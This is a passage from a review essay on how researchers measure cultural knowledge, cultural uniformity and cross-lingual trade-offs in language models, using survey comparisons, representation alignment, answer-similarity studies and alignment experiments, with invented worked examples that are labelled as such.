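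On some topics, models had higher competence scores than the human respondents. Pothugunta and Lalor warn against reading this as better cultural knowledge, since the score measures closeness to the majority. The distinction matters more for values than for facts. Someone who disagrees with most of a village about which plants are poisonous is probably wrong, but someone who disagrees about religion may still understand the local culture well.

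The comparison of strength is also hard to interpret, because the 60 sets of model answers vary with the model and prompt, and there is no particular reason for that variation to equal the variation among Peruvians. The result shows that this collection of models is too uniform to stand in for a population, which is useful to anyone who wants to simulate a survey, but it is weaker evidence about whether one deployed model serves Peruvians well. Most of the ten models are also old. Match rates for different subjects are not strictly comparable, because questions with fewer options are easier to match.

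A strong consensus may come from the model itself. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gave one model four personas for each of 20 countries and asked them about 310 moral dilemmas. All 20 panels passed the eigenvalue test easily, with a median ratio of about 23 for the smaller of two Qwen models. This shows that the four personas are not unrelated caricatures, which is what the paper uses the test to establish. But the same model produced all four, and their answers agreed about 95% of the time, so passing the test is poor evidence of a culture that real people share.

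Cultural Consensus Theory measures agreement on answers to a fixed set of questions. Two villages could agree that their country has *demokaraasi* while one means elections and the other means fair shares. To get closer to people's own categories, Kumbale, Dixit and Dev (2026) derived a set of cultural facets from open-ended survey responses in nine countries. They measured how important each facet was to people in each country and compared this with its emphasis in model-generated text. Grouping the responses into facets can still merge local distinctions.

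### The structure of variation between countries

A person who has never been to Bolivia may still guess that its food is more like Peru's than Poland's. In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue that a model needs this sort of ability, roughly that of handling unfamiliar cultures, more than a stock of cultural facts. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* (ICML 2026) proposes a way to measure this ability and applies it to eight models, covering 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion and currency.

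*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes how researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives to each answer on a full list. They then compare these probabilities for each pair of countries to produce a table of how similarly the model treats them. Two numbers summarise the table. Effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns in it. The spectral gap ratio is high when the countries resemble one another and low when they differ.

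The standard definitions show how this works, though the paper's own formulas may differ in detail. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of the table, from largest to smallest, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be their shares of the total. Then:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

gap ratio = λ₁ / λ₂

Take three countries whose food overlaps by half:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
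| Country A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Country B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Country C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The sum in the formula comes to 0.87, the effective rank is e^0.87, or about 2.4, and the gap ratio is 4. Other patterns of overlap give different results:

| Pattern | Overlap A–B, A–C, B–C | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap ratio | Example in the study |
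|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nearly alike | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 2.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.2 | 58 | House numbers |
| Two alike, one separate | 0.95, 0, 0 | 1.95, 1, 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.95 | Religion |
| Partial overlap | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.4 | 4 | Food |
| Nothing in common | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 1 | Currency |

The examples in the last column come from the study, but the numbers are invented. Religion and food have similar effective ranks here but different gap ratios.

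All eight models treated food like currency, with a lot of variation and no shared structure. The researchers conclude that the models have learned national food as a set of separate, stereotyped labels, without the ingredients and dishes that neighbouring countries share. This would be an unusual kind of flattening, because the models would exaggerate the differences between countries and lose what they have in common.

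For a human benchmark, 80 people from 16 world regions, five from each, ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They placed house numbers and convenience foods near the common end, and national dishes and currency near the country-specific end. People and models therefore seem to agree that national dishes vary a great deal between countries. They can differ only over whether that variation has a regional pattern, which the ranking does not capture. The case against the models is clearer for convenience foods. The benchmark also measures only expectations, and five people per region may be wrong about what people eat around the world.

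Swapping the country names in the table leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, so a model that grouped Bolivia with Poland and Peru with Japan could get the same two numbers as one that grouped neighbours. A good score therefore means that a model has the right amount and kind of variation, but evaluators need a separate check that it has put the countries in the right places.

The researchers also tested whether their measure predicts how well models perform on a practical task. GPT-4o played users based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to them over 1,200 conversations. A judge scored how well the recipe suited the user and how thoroughly the model had first explored the user's needs. The Llama models, which had scored well on cultural structure, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes. Google's Gemma models lagged, although they had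 done well on older tests of facts. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample without knowing which model was which, and their rankings were close to the judge's. However, they found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

This is encouraging for the measure, but with six models from a few families, some other difference between Llama and Gemma could explain the result. Larger models did not consistently score better on structure, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter one. The study tested only open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, and only in English, so it does not show how the leading commercial models would do.

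Where surveys exist, researchers can compare a model's estimates with measured data instead of people's expectations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) covers 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. For each scenario, the researchers divided the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey averages. GPT-5's estimates were on average 49% as spread out as the survey averages. The researchers also calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, to check whether the model ranked the societies in the right order.

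Average error can favor a model that misses the differences between countries over one that captures them. Suppose three countries score 30, 50 and 70 on some value. A model that answers 50 for each has an average error of 13.3. A model that answers 45, 65 and 85 has an average error of 15, though it gets every difference between the countries exactly right. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of the scale. The paper ranked the models by distance from the survey values and by a measure it calls the deviation ratio. The two rankings agreed on the top three models but ordered the next six differently.

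### Similarity of internal representations

A language model represents a word or phrase as a list of numbers that gives its position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Words with related meanings tend to lie near each other. If the French words for "failure", "purchase" and "lizard" are arranged much like the English ones, a rotation should align the two sets.

Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this with 4,397 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary database that links words with the same meaning, in English and six other languages. They used 3,000 concepts to find the best rotation and held back the other 1,397. If X contains the positions of the French words and Y those of the English ones, the method looks for the rotation W that makes WX as close as possible to Y:

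W* = arg min ‖WX − Y‖, where W can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it

The score is the percentage of held-back concepts whose nearest English concept after rotation is the correct match. Llama-2-13B scored 63% for abstract concepts in French but only 2% in Thai. Aya-101, which was built to cover many languages, scored 58% in French and 33% in Thai. Even without rotation, Llama-2-13B matched about three in five French concepts correctly. These models are several generations old, and their scores are better evidence of which languages they had linked to English than of what current models can do.

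Peng and Søgaard also fitted the rotation with the test concepts included, to find the highest score a rotation could reach. Most models scored high, which they took as a sign that concepts have nearly the same arrangement in each language. But Llama-2-13B uses 5,120 numbers per concept, more than there were concepts to match, so a rotation can line up many pairs that have little in common. A fair test would shuffle the pairs, refit the rotation, and measure how much the score drops.

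All the concepts in Peng and Søgaard's test exist in all seven WordNets, so the right answer is always that the two words match. The test can therefore detect a model that fails to connect equivalent words, but not one that equates words with different meanings. Suppose models represent each concept with two numbers, one for how much it involves elections and one for how much it involves fair shares. "Democracy" in the procedural sense is at (1, 0). A model that has learned both senses of *demokaraasi* might put it at (0.7, 0.7), while a model that has collapsed it into the English concept would put it at (1, 0). Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, is 0.71 for the first model and 1 for the second, so the second scores as better aligned even though it has missed the fair-shares sense.

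Abstract concepts aligned better than physical ones in all the models that Peng and Søgaard compared. They attribute this to word frequency. The abstract words appeared about 104,000 times each on average in English Wikipedia, and the physical ones about 29,000 times. They did not control for frequency, but if they are right, common political words such as "democracy" and "freedom" may align closely just because they are common, so a high score for these words would not be enough to show that a model understands them.

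An evaluator could make the measure useful by calculating the average similarity separately for the 60 pairs that experts call equivalent and the 40 they call different. Averages of 0.85 and 0.5 would suggest that the model represents the distinction, whereas an average of 0.9 on both sets would suggest that it does not. The evaluator would still have to check whether the distinction affects the model's answers, because a model could store two concepts separately and still give the same answer for both.

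Some newer methods test for more specific features than overall closeness. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) probes a model's internal representations of different cultures for the sources of errors in its text. *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Zou, Jiao and Hu) breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components and finds some that respond selectively to particular cultures, even when the wording or the task changes. That stability suggests that these components track more than surface vocabulary, but it does not show that they track distinctions people in those cultures would recognise. *Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li) examines a model's output instead, using a creative writing task meant to show whether the model works within a culture's own way of thinking or only translates a dominant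 culture.

### Whether a score means the same thing in each country

Every measure that relies on surveys or labels assumes that people in different countries understand them the same way. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. It holds if two people with the same underlying attitude tend to give the same answers regardless of their group.

Suppose someone's answer on a ten-point scale is a + b × attitude. If b is 1 in two countries but a is 0 in the first and 2 in the second, perhaps because politeness pushes answers up, then someone with an attitude of 5 will answer 5 in the first country and 7 in the second. The national averages will differ by two points even if attitudes are identical. If b also differs, a one-point change in the answer reflects a different change in attitude in each country. Researchers can test for these differences when several questions measure the same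 attitude. They fit a model to the data from both countries, force a and b for each question to be equal across the countries, and check whether the fit becomes noticeably worse.

The questions must first measure the same concept in both places. A Senegalese respondent who says that the country is very democratic may be thinking about elections, fair shares or both. If a language model predicts a lower score, it might have misjudged Senegalese opinion, or it might have understood the question as a political scientist would. Pothugunta and Lalor take the survey's questions as given, so they cannot tell from their match rates which explanation is right. It is also unclear whether a model's answers reflect any stable attitude, which makes it difficult to treat models as another group of respondents.

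Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed content safety ratings in six datasets and found that raters' cultural zone explained some of the variation even after controlling for other demographic differences. About 10% of the items were culturally sensitive, meaning that a dataset with too little cultural variety among its raters would probably mislabel them as safe. This is good evidence that raters from different cultures apply the label differently. It does not establish whether they mean different things by "unsafe", which would be a difference of ontology, or agree on the meaning but set different thresholds. Language models could not reliably replace the raters, but they helped identify the items that most needed human attention.

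Models' answers to survey questions can also change with the wording of the prompt, and Pothugunta and Lalor cite earlier work that found such evaluations fragile. *Repertoires, Not Scores*, another paper at ICML 2026, argues against treating these answers as noise. Many sociologists now think of culture less as a fixed set of values than as a repertoire that people draw on differently in different situations. Someone may be blunt with a brother and indirect with a boss, so a model that gave the same answer in both situations would misrepresent that person even though its answers were stable.

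The paper proposes a ratio, called persistence, to separate sensible adaptation from noise. The numerator is how much a model's preferences shift when the situation changes in a way that matters, and the denominator is how much they shift when only incidental details change. If changing the listener from brother to boss moves an answer by 0.6 points and rewording the question moves it by 0.2, persistence is 3. If both changes move it by 0.4, persistence is 1, and the apparent adaptation is no larger than the noise. A high ratio shows only that the model responds to the situation, possibly with a stereotype, so the paper also compares the model's answers with those of people in the same situations.

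Someone has to decide which changes to a prompt matter, and this can depend on what the model has already been told about the user. The language of a question is a reasonable clue to the user's culture when there is no other. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) describes a case in which the instructions specify a British user, but the model answers an ambiguous question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. The change of language should not matter here, because the model has better information about the user.

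Local experts may disagree for reasons that discussion can't resolve. Zaghouani recommends treating disagreement between annotators as information. Kappa is too crude for this, since it gives the same 0.58 whether the 20 disputed pairs are unrelated mistakes or all concern whether religious authority is part of a concept. Cultural Consensus Theory is better suited, but it requires more than two experts. If twenty Egyptian experts judged the same 100 pairs and the first eigenvalue was less than three times the second, it would be a mistake to merge their verdicts into one Egyptian answer key. If the split were between constitutional lawyers and religious scholars, a model that matched 85% of the lawyers' verdicts and 55% of the scholars' would average 70%, which doesn't describe its agreement with either group.

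## Whether general models flatten cultural distinctions

Researchers use the word "flattening" for two different faults. A model may have a foreign default, meaning that it gives users in many countries the values or answers of one culture. Or it may be narrow, meaning that it gives nearly the same answer every time to a question that people would answer in many ways. In this invented case, three models suggest breakfasts to a hundred users in Japan and a hundred in Mexico:

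| Model | Suggestions in Japan | Suggestions in Mexico | Foreign default? | Narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pancakes, cereal, bagels and twenty other American breakfasts | The same mixture | Yes | No |
| B | Always rice with grilled fish | Always chilaquiles | No | Yes |
| C | Always pancakes | Always pancakes | Yes | Yes |

Telling model A where its users live might fix it. Model B's answers already vary by country, but they leave out most of what people there eat. They also exaggerate the difference between the two countries, since some people in both eat cereal. The models in the ICML 2026 study made a similar mistake by treating national dishes as unrelated labels.

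### Whose values a model gives by default

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether a model that learns a language well also picks up the values of its speakers, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Because models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, the researchers asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write down their replies, instead of asking for its own opinion. GPT-3.5 then labelled each reply as for or against.

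The researchers compared the share in favour with answers to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the population put the topics in the same order of popularity and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The prompts never named a country, so the researchers treated a request in Danish as coming from a Danish user.

Among Google's three Gemma models, those that did better on language tests also matched people's values better in all four languages. Three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, showed no such pattern. In the table, a positive slope means that OpenAI models with better language scores matched local values better. The last column covers all six models.

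| Language | Slope for OpenAI models | Models closer to US values than to local ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | +0.11 (p = 0.04) | 6 of 6 |
| Portuguese | +0.09 (p = 0.10) | 0 of 6 |
| Danish | +0.01 (p = 0.89) | 3 of 6 |
| Dutch | −0.19 (p = 0.004) | 5 of 6 |

In the published version, Rystrøm and colleagues added a third model family, AI2's OLMo, and again found no consistent link between language ability and cultural fit.

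The highest correlation with human opinion among the original six models was only about 0.4, partly because of noise. The models' answers varied more between runs than human survey results do when researchers resample the respondents, and the more consistent models matched people better. Noise limits how closely a model's answers can correlate with real opinion. If two runs of a model correlate at 0.25, for example, neither can be expected to correlate with real opinion above √0.25, or 0.5.

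The populations also hold similar opinions. Most pairs of countries in the study had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model could match Danes fairly well by giving American answers. A lean towards the United States in this study means that a model fits American opinions better than similar opinions elsewhere.

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) chose countries that differ more: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. They gave eight models Hofstede's survey, whose 24 questions yield six scores for traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Each model took the survey 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each of the six countries. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the gaps between their six scores, so a distance of 60 means an average gap of 10 points per score.

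When no country was named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, was the closest of all, at a distance of 52, and Claude Opus 4 was the furthest of the five, at 114. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries. A developer's nationality did not predict whether its model was closest to the United States.

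Naming the country brought seven of the eight models closer to the six countries' scores overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from those scores fell from 1,037 to 792, which is still an average gap of 22 points per score. Llama 3.1 moved further from the scores of five of the six countries.

The strangest case was France. When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones. GPT-5's answers were 159 points from France's scores and 75 from those of the United States. The models seem to have answered as generic Westerners, a foreign default that persisted even though the instruction named the country.

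Luther and Brown attribute the models' leanings to their training data, though they did not examine that data. Answers from fifty runs of one model are also not much like answers from fifty people. But the results fit an earlier evaluation of five GPT models, summarised in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the later versions, naming a country improved the match for 71–81% of countries.

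### Newer models with the country named

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four much newer models on 40 countries. They asked each model to predict the distribution of a population's answers to ten World Values Survey questions, then plotted the predictions on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and covers matters such as religion and obedience. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance and participation.

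The distances below are the average distance from a model's position to each country's most recent survey position. The last column shows where a model placed the countries significantly closer together than they really are. A ratio of 1 would mean the countries were as spread out as in the survey.

| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Differences between countries too small? |
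|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | On both axes (traditional–secular 0.65, survival–self-expression 0.88) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | No |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | On survival–self-expression (0.77) |

Most of the distance in the first column would remain even if the default favoured no country. No single answer can be right for 40 countries, and a model that put the unnamed population exactly at the centre of the map would still be 0.40 away from the countries on average.

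The other columns are evidence against the claim that a model serving many countries must lose the differences between their values. Two of the four models kept those differences at about full size on both axes, and all four placed most countries roughly in the correct position. However, the average error was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five least accurately placed countries were in East and Southeast Asia.

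This test favours the models because researchers have published and discussed World Values Survey results for decades, so a model may have been trained on the numbers it has to predict. GPT-5 did worse in the 2026 study of everyday norms, where it understated the differences between societies. Predicting how Thais would answer a survey is also different from giving a Thai user suitable advice.

A model can distinguish Japan from Jordan and still miss much of how each has changed. Daryani and colleagues also found this kind of flattening, which comparisons at one date cannot detect. Ten of the countries had moved steadily in one direction over about two decades. When the prompt named the years, the models reproduced a median of only 45% to 68% of that movement. Six other countries had reversed direction. The models made a sharp turn at the right time and covered at least half the real distance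 in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model. When the prompt named no year, the answers resembled surveys taken on average 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one.

### How narrow the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied the second fault. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, based on real chatbot conversations, from every model they tested, including 25 models they describe in detail. They then measured how similar the answers were in meaning, using cosine similarity.

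Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. In the paper's main example, 25 models gave 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time, and the answers formed only two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

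Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute both the example and the original paper's interpretation of similarity. They obtained 2,150 of the original project's answers, from 43 models, and collected 750 new ones from 15 other models. A language model labelled what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers and 80.5% of the new ones, while weaving appeared in 3.3% and 13.6% respectively. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones. This corrects the original description of the answers, but it hardly makes the models look more varied. The better objection to the example is that time produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

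Schaeffer and colleagues also criticize the baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and these had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor about a river and another about a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than the first baseline suggested.

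Neither paper shows how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many human writers might also choose that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took the human baseline for *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They used 390 requests in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, and collected 50 answers per request from each of 23 open-weight models.

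| Pairs of answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The headline result is the difference between the first and last rows, but it compares one model with several people. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that people hear from many other people but often consult the same model. That is reasonable if the concern is a model's influence. The second row is the right one for testing whether models as a group are less varied than people as a group, and using it shrinks the gap from 0.200 to 0.093.

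Basque was the exception in that second comparison, as people's answers resembled one another more than different models' answers did. Answers from a single model were still more alike than people's. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in Basque, which made their answers look varied. In general, the better a model was at translating into a language, the more uniform its answers in that language tended to be. This link remained when the researchers left out cases where models often failed to answer in the right language. It is only a correlation, but it gives no reason to expect better language skills to bring more variety.

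The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have inflated their similarity. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap on the two measures where the researchers tried it. A more serious limitation is that ten of the 13 languages are European and none is from South Asia or Africa.

### Variety within a culture and differences between cultures

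A model could answer every Japanese request for a spring poem with one about cherry blossom and every Dutch request with one about tulips. Its poems would show very little variety within either language, but the Japanese poems would be clearly different from the Dutch ones. Another model could write fifty different poems in Dutch and the same fifty in Japanese, which would give each language variety without any difference between the two.

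Statisticians separate the two by splitting the total variation in a set of answers:

total variance = average variance within countries + variance between country averages

Suppose people in two countries of equal size average 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale, with a variance of 4 within each country. The variance between the averages is also 4, so the total is 8. A model that always answers 3 for the first country and 7 for the second preserves the full difference between the countries, but its total variance is only 4, half that of the people's answers.

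Davey and colleagues measured only the first kind of variation. The volunteers wrote different requests in each language, so the study cannot show whether a model gives Japanese and Dutch users the same answer to the same question. Its results fit either of the two poetry-writing models.

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) asked six small models to play survey respondents from 14 countries, with details such as age, education and social class. They then trained the models further on real World Values Survey answers and tested them again. Every model matched human answers better after training, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but its answers for different countries became much more alike. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, real people from different countries scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards.

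Because of how the study scores fit, a model's fit can improve as its answers become less varied. Suppose 60% of a population chooses A and 40% chooses B. A model that answers in those proportions will match a randomly chosen person's answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always answers A will match 60% of the time, so it scores higher even though it never gives the minority's answer.

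The human figure of 37.9 overstates what the models lost, because it includes ordinary disagreement between individuals, even those from the same country. A model that always gave each country's majority answer would score well below 37.9 while still responding to the country. But some of the trained models scored too low for this to be the full explanation. One version of Gemma 2 scored 0.5, meaning it gave practically the same answers for all 14 countries. It became this uniform even though its training data left out the United States and Australia. Zhang and colleagues show that a better average match can hide a loss of differences between countries, at least in models of up to nine billion parameters.

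### The same proverb in different languages

A more direct way to look for lost distinctions is to give a model equivalent material in several languages and compare the results. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) did this with 414 proverbs in 15 languages. In an Arabic proverb, someone who doesn't know a falcon will roast it. The English proverb "you never miss the water till the well runs dry" makes a similar point about appreciating things, but the falcon is also associated with prestige in Arab cultures.

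Four open models wrote about 13,000 short stories, some from a proverb in its original language and some from a counterpart in another language. The stories usually kept the lesson but changed the characters and setting. A model given the Arabic proverb "The dogs bark, but the caravan moves on" wrote about a man called Ahmed and a difficult desert journey. The German version led to a story about a romance writer who keeps working despite distractions.

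The language of the prompt affected the stories, but a measure that checked only whether the lesson stayed the same would have missed this. Alshaalan and colleagues examined 500 pairs of stories with very similar meanings and found that 96% differed in who took action. That figure is a poor estimate for stories in general, because the researchers selected the pairs partly for differences of this kind. A model may also change its characters when it writes two stories from the same prompt, so not every difference can be attributed to language.

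It is also unclear whether the differences are cultural. A desert caravan may be an Arab setting or a cliché suggested by the word "caravan", and nothing about the romance writer is especially German. No readers from the relevant cultures judged the stories. A model could change the setting with the language and still follow one culture's storytelling conventions in every story.

Stories by different models were again alike, with similarities between 0.78 and 0.88. Stories about the same proverb should resemble one another anyway, so interpreting this range requires the kind of baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues asked for. The experiment is evidence against the idea that these models produce one identical story in every language, but it does not show whether they preserve the distinctions that people in each culture care about.

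### Writing with AI suggestions

Narrow or foreign answers matter more if people adopt them as their own. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several controlled studies of this. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a language model produced a less varied set. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike. These experiments did not compare cultures.

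*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether general models make writing from different cultures more alike. The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. The researchers randomly assigned people to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words whenever the writer paused. The model received the topic but not the writer's country. Its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

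Suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans, in style as well as content, and some Indians described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. Essays by people from the same country also became more alike. Both of the model's faults therefore seem to have carried over into people's writing. Because the experiment assigned suggestions at random, it supports a causal conclusion better than a comparison of people who choose to use AI with people who don't.

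The Indian participants also relied on the model more. Suggestions supplied about 53% of the text in their essays, compared with 42% for the Americans. Both groups finished faster with help, with no statistically significant difference in time saved. But the Indians wrote more slowly for each suggestion they accepted, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that the suggestions suited them less.

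The paper's evidence that Indians had to edit more is weak. Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. The statistical test treats 100 resamplings of the same data as independent observations, which makes this small difference look far more certain than it is.

Other parts of the experiment's design could have made the effect larger or smaller. People in India who do paid tasks on an English-language platform probably know more about American culture than most Indians, which leaves less room for change. But everyone wrote in English, and a model that completed sentences in Hindi or Tamil might suggest different foods. GPT-4o is also several generations old. The newer models that Daryani and colleagues tested can accurately describe much about national values, but only when someone names the country.

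In preliminary tests, Agarwal and colleagues saw GPT-4o switch to Indian suggestions once the text provided an Indian context, so the model had the relevant knowledge. A chatbot user can supply that context in the first message, but autocomplete gives the writer no separate place to do so, and the first suggestions appear before the writer has typed enough to reveal it.

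## What consistency across languages costs in local answers

Comparing finished models cannot show that generality reduces local knowledge, because the models also differ in data, size and training. A better test is to make one model more consistent across languages and check whether its local answers get worse. Han and colleagues ran this test in the paper that supplied the examples of water in the body and the emergency number.

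Cross-lingual alignment means training or steering a model so that the same content in different languages has similar internal representations. Developers use it to carry facts learned in English over into other languages. The risk is that the model also represents a Greek question about the emergency number much like its English translation.

### The transfer-localization plane

Han and colleagues give each alignment method two scores, both measured as changes from the same unaligned model:

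transfer = accuracy on universal questions after alignment − accuracy before

localization = accuracy on cultural questions after alignment − accuracy before

The universal questions come from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects in many languages. The cultural ones come from BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about particular places. Han and colleagues plot one score against the other on what they call the transfer-localization plane. A method that raises the universal score but lowers the cultural one makes the model more consistent across languages but causes what they call cultural erasure.

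BLEnD questions normally name a place. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that asks which sport men in Ireland most like to watch and offers baseball, basketball, cricket and football. Without "in Ireland", any of the four could be right, depending on the country. Han and colleagues had a language model delete the place names, so the language of the question was the only clue to the country. They scored Greek questions by the answers for Greece, Spanish ones by those for Spain and Arabic ones by those for Algeria, so an Arabic answer that was right for Egypt but not for Algeria was marked wrong.

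### Four ways to align languages

The researchers started with the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which had only been pretrained, and applied four methods to it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. The model has 48 layers, each of which adjusts the numbers that represent the text and passes them to the next.

Multilingual instruction tuning is the mildest form of training. The researchers took 6,000 English requests with answers, machine-translated them into the six languages, and trained the model to produce the answers. This procedure doesn't compare languages directly, so any alignment is a by-product of training on the same content in all of them.

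Middle-layer alignment alternates that training with a second exercise on pairs of translated sentences. It averages the model's representation of each sentence at layer 24 and calculates a contrastive loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

loss = −ln [ exp(cos(s, t)) / Σ exp(cos(s, b)) ]

Here s is a sentence, t is its translation, and b runs over all the candidate translations in the same training batch, including t. Suppose an English sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its Greek translation and 0.5 and 0.3 with two unrelated Greek sentences. The loss is 0.85. If training changes the three similarities to 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.64. Training therefore moves a sentence closer to its translation and further from unrelated sentences.

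Cross-lingual optimization adapts preference training. Given a Greek request, the model learns to prefer the Greek answer to the English one, and given an English request it learns the reverse. Half the weight goes to this preference and half to ordinary training on the non-English answers. The preference teaches the model which language to reply in, because the two answers have the same content, which was written in English and then translated into Greek.

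The fourth method, English steering, involves no training. The researchers run the same questions through the model in English and in another language, and average the difference between the representations h at one layer. They then add twice that difference whenever the model answers in the other language:

v = average of [h(English question) − h(same question in the other language)]

new h = h + 2v

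### What the model gained and lost

Before alignment, the model correctly answered 58.9% of the universal questions and 47.6% of the cultural ones, averaged over the six languages. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Method | Universal questions | Cultural questions | Smallest and largest cultural loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English steering | +0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 (Indonesian), 2.0 (Chinese) |
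| Multilingual instruction tuning | +0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 (Indonesian), 1.5 (Korean) |
| Cross-lingual optimization | +1.9 | −3.4 | 0.7 (Chinese), 7.2 (Arabic) |
| Middle-layer alignment | +2.3 | −2.7 | 0.2 (Spanish), 6.1 (Greek) |

All four methods gained on one test and lost on the other, consistent with a trade-off, but the size of the loss relative to the gain varied. Middle-layer alignment beat cross-lingual optimization on both scores, so some of the loss from cross-lingual optimization was not needed for its gain. Middle-layer alignment raised the universal scores for Spanish and Greek by similar amounts, 1.9 and 2.2 points, but on the other test Spanish lost almost nothing and Greek lost six points.

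The aligned models also moved towards the answers of English-speaking countries. About 40% of the cultural questions included the American or British answer as an option, and the models chose it more often as training went on. This suggests that training shifted the models towards one culture's answers, on top of any general forgetting.

It is less clear that alignment itself causes the shift toward English-speaking habits. The conversations in the training data were translations from English, so a model could pick up those habits from their content even if its representations never converged. The two strong methods also used a peak learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, ten times higher than the one used for instruction tuning. Larger steps tend to disturb more of what a model already does. Training on conversations written in Greece, at the same learning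 rate, would help separate these explanations.

### Steering at two depths

Han and colleagues then asked whether the lost answers were still in the model. They built a second steering vector by taking the model's representation of a cultural question that names its country and subtracting the representation of the same question without the country. Adding this vector pushes the model towards a local answer.

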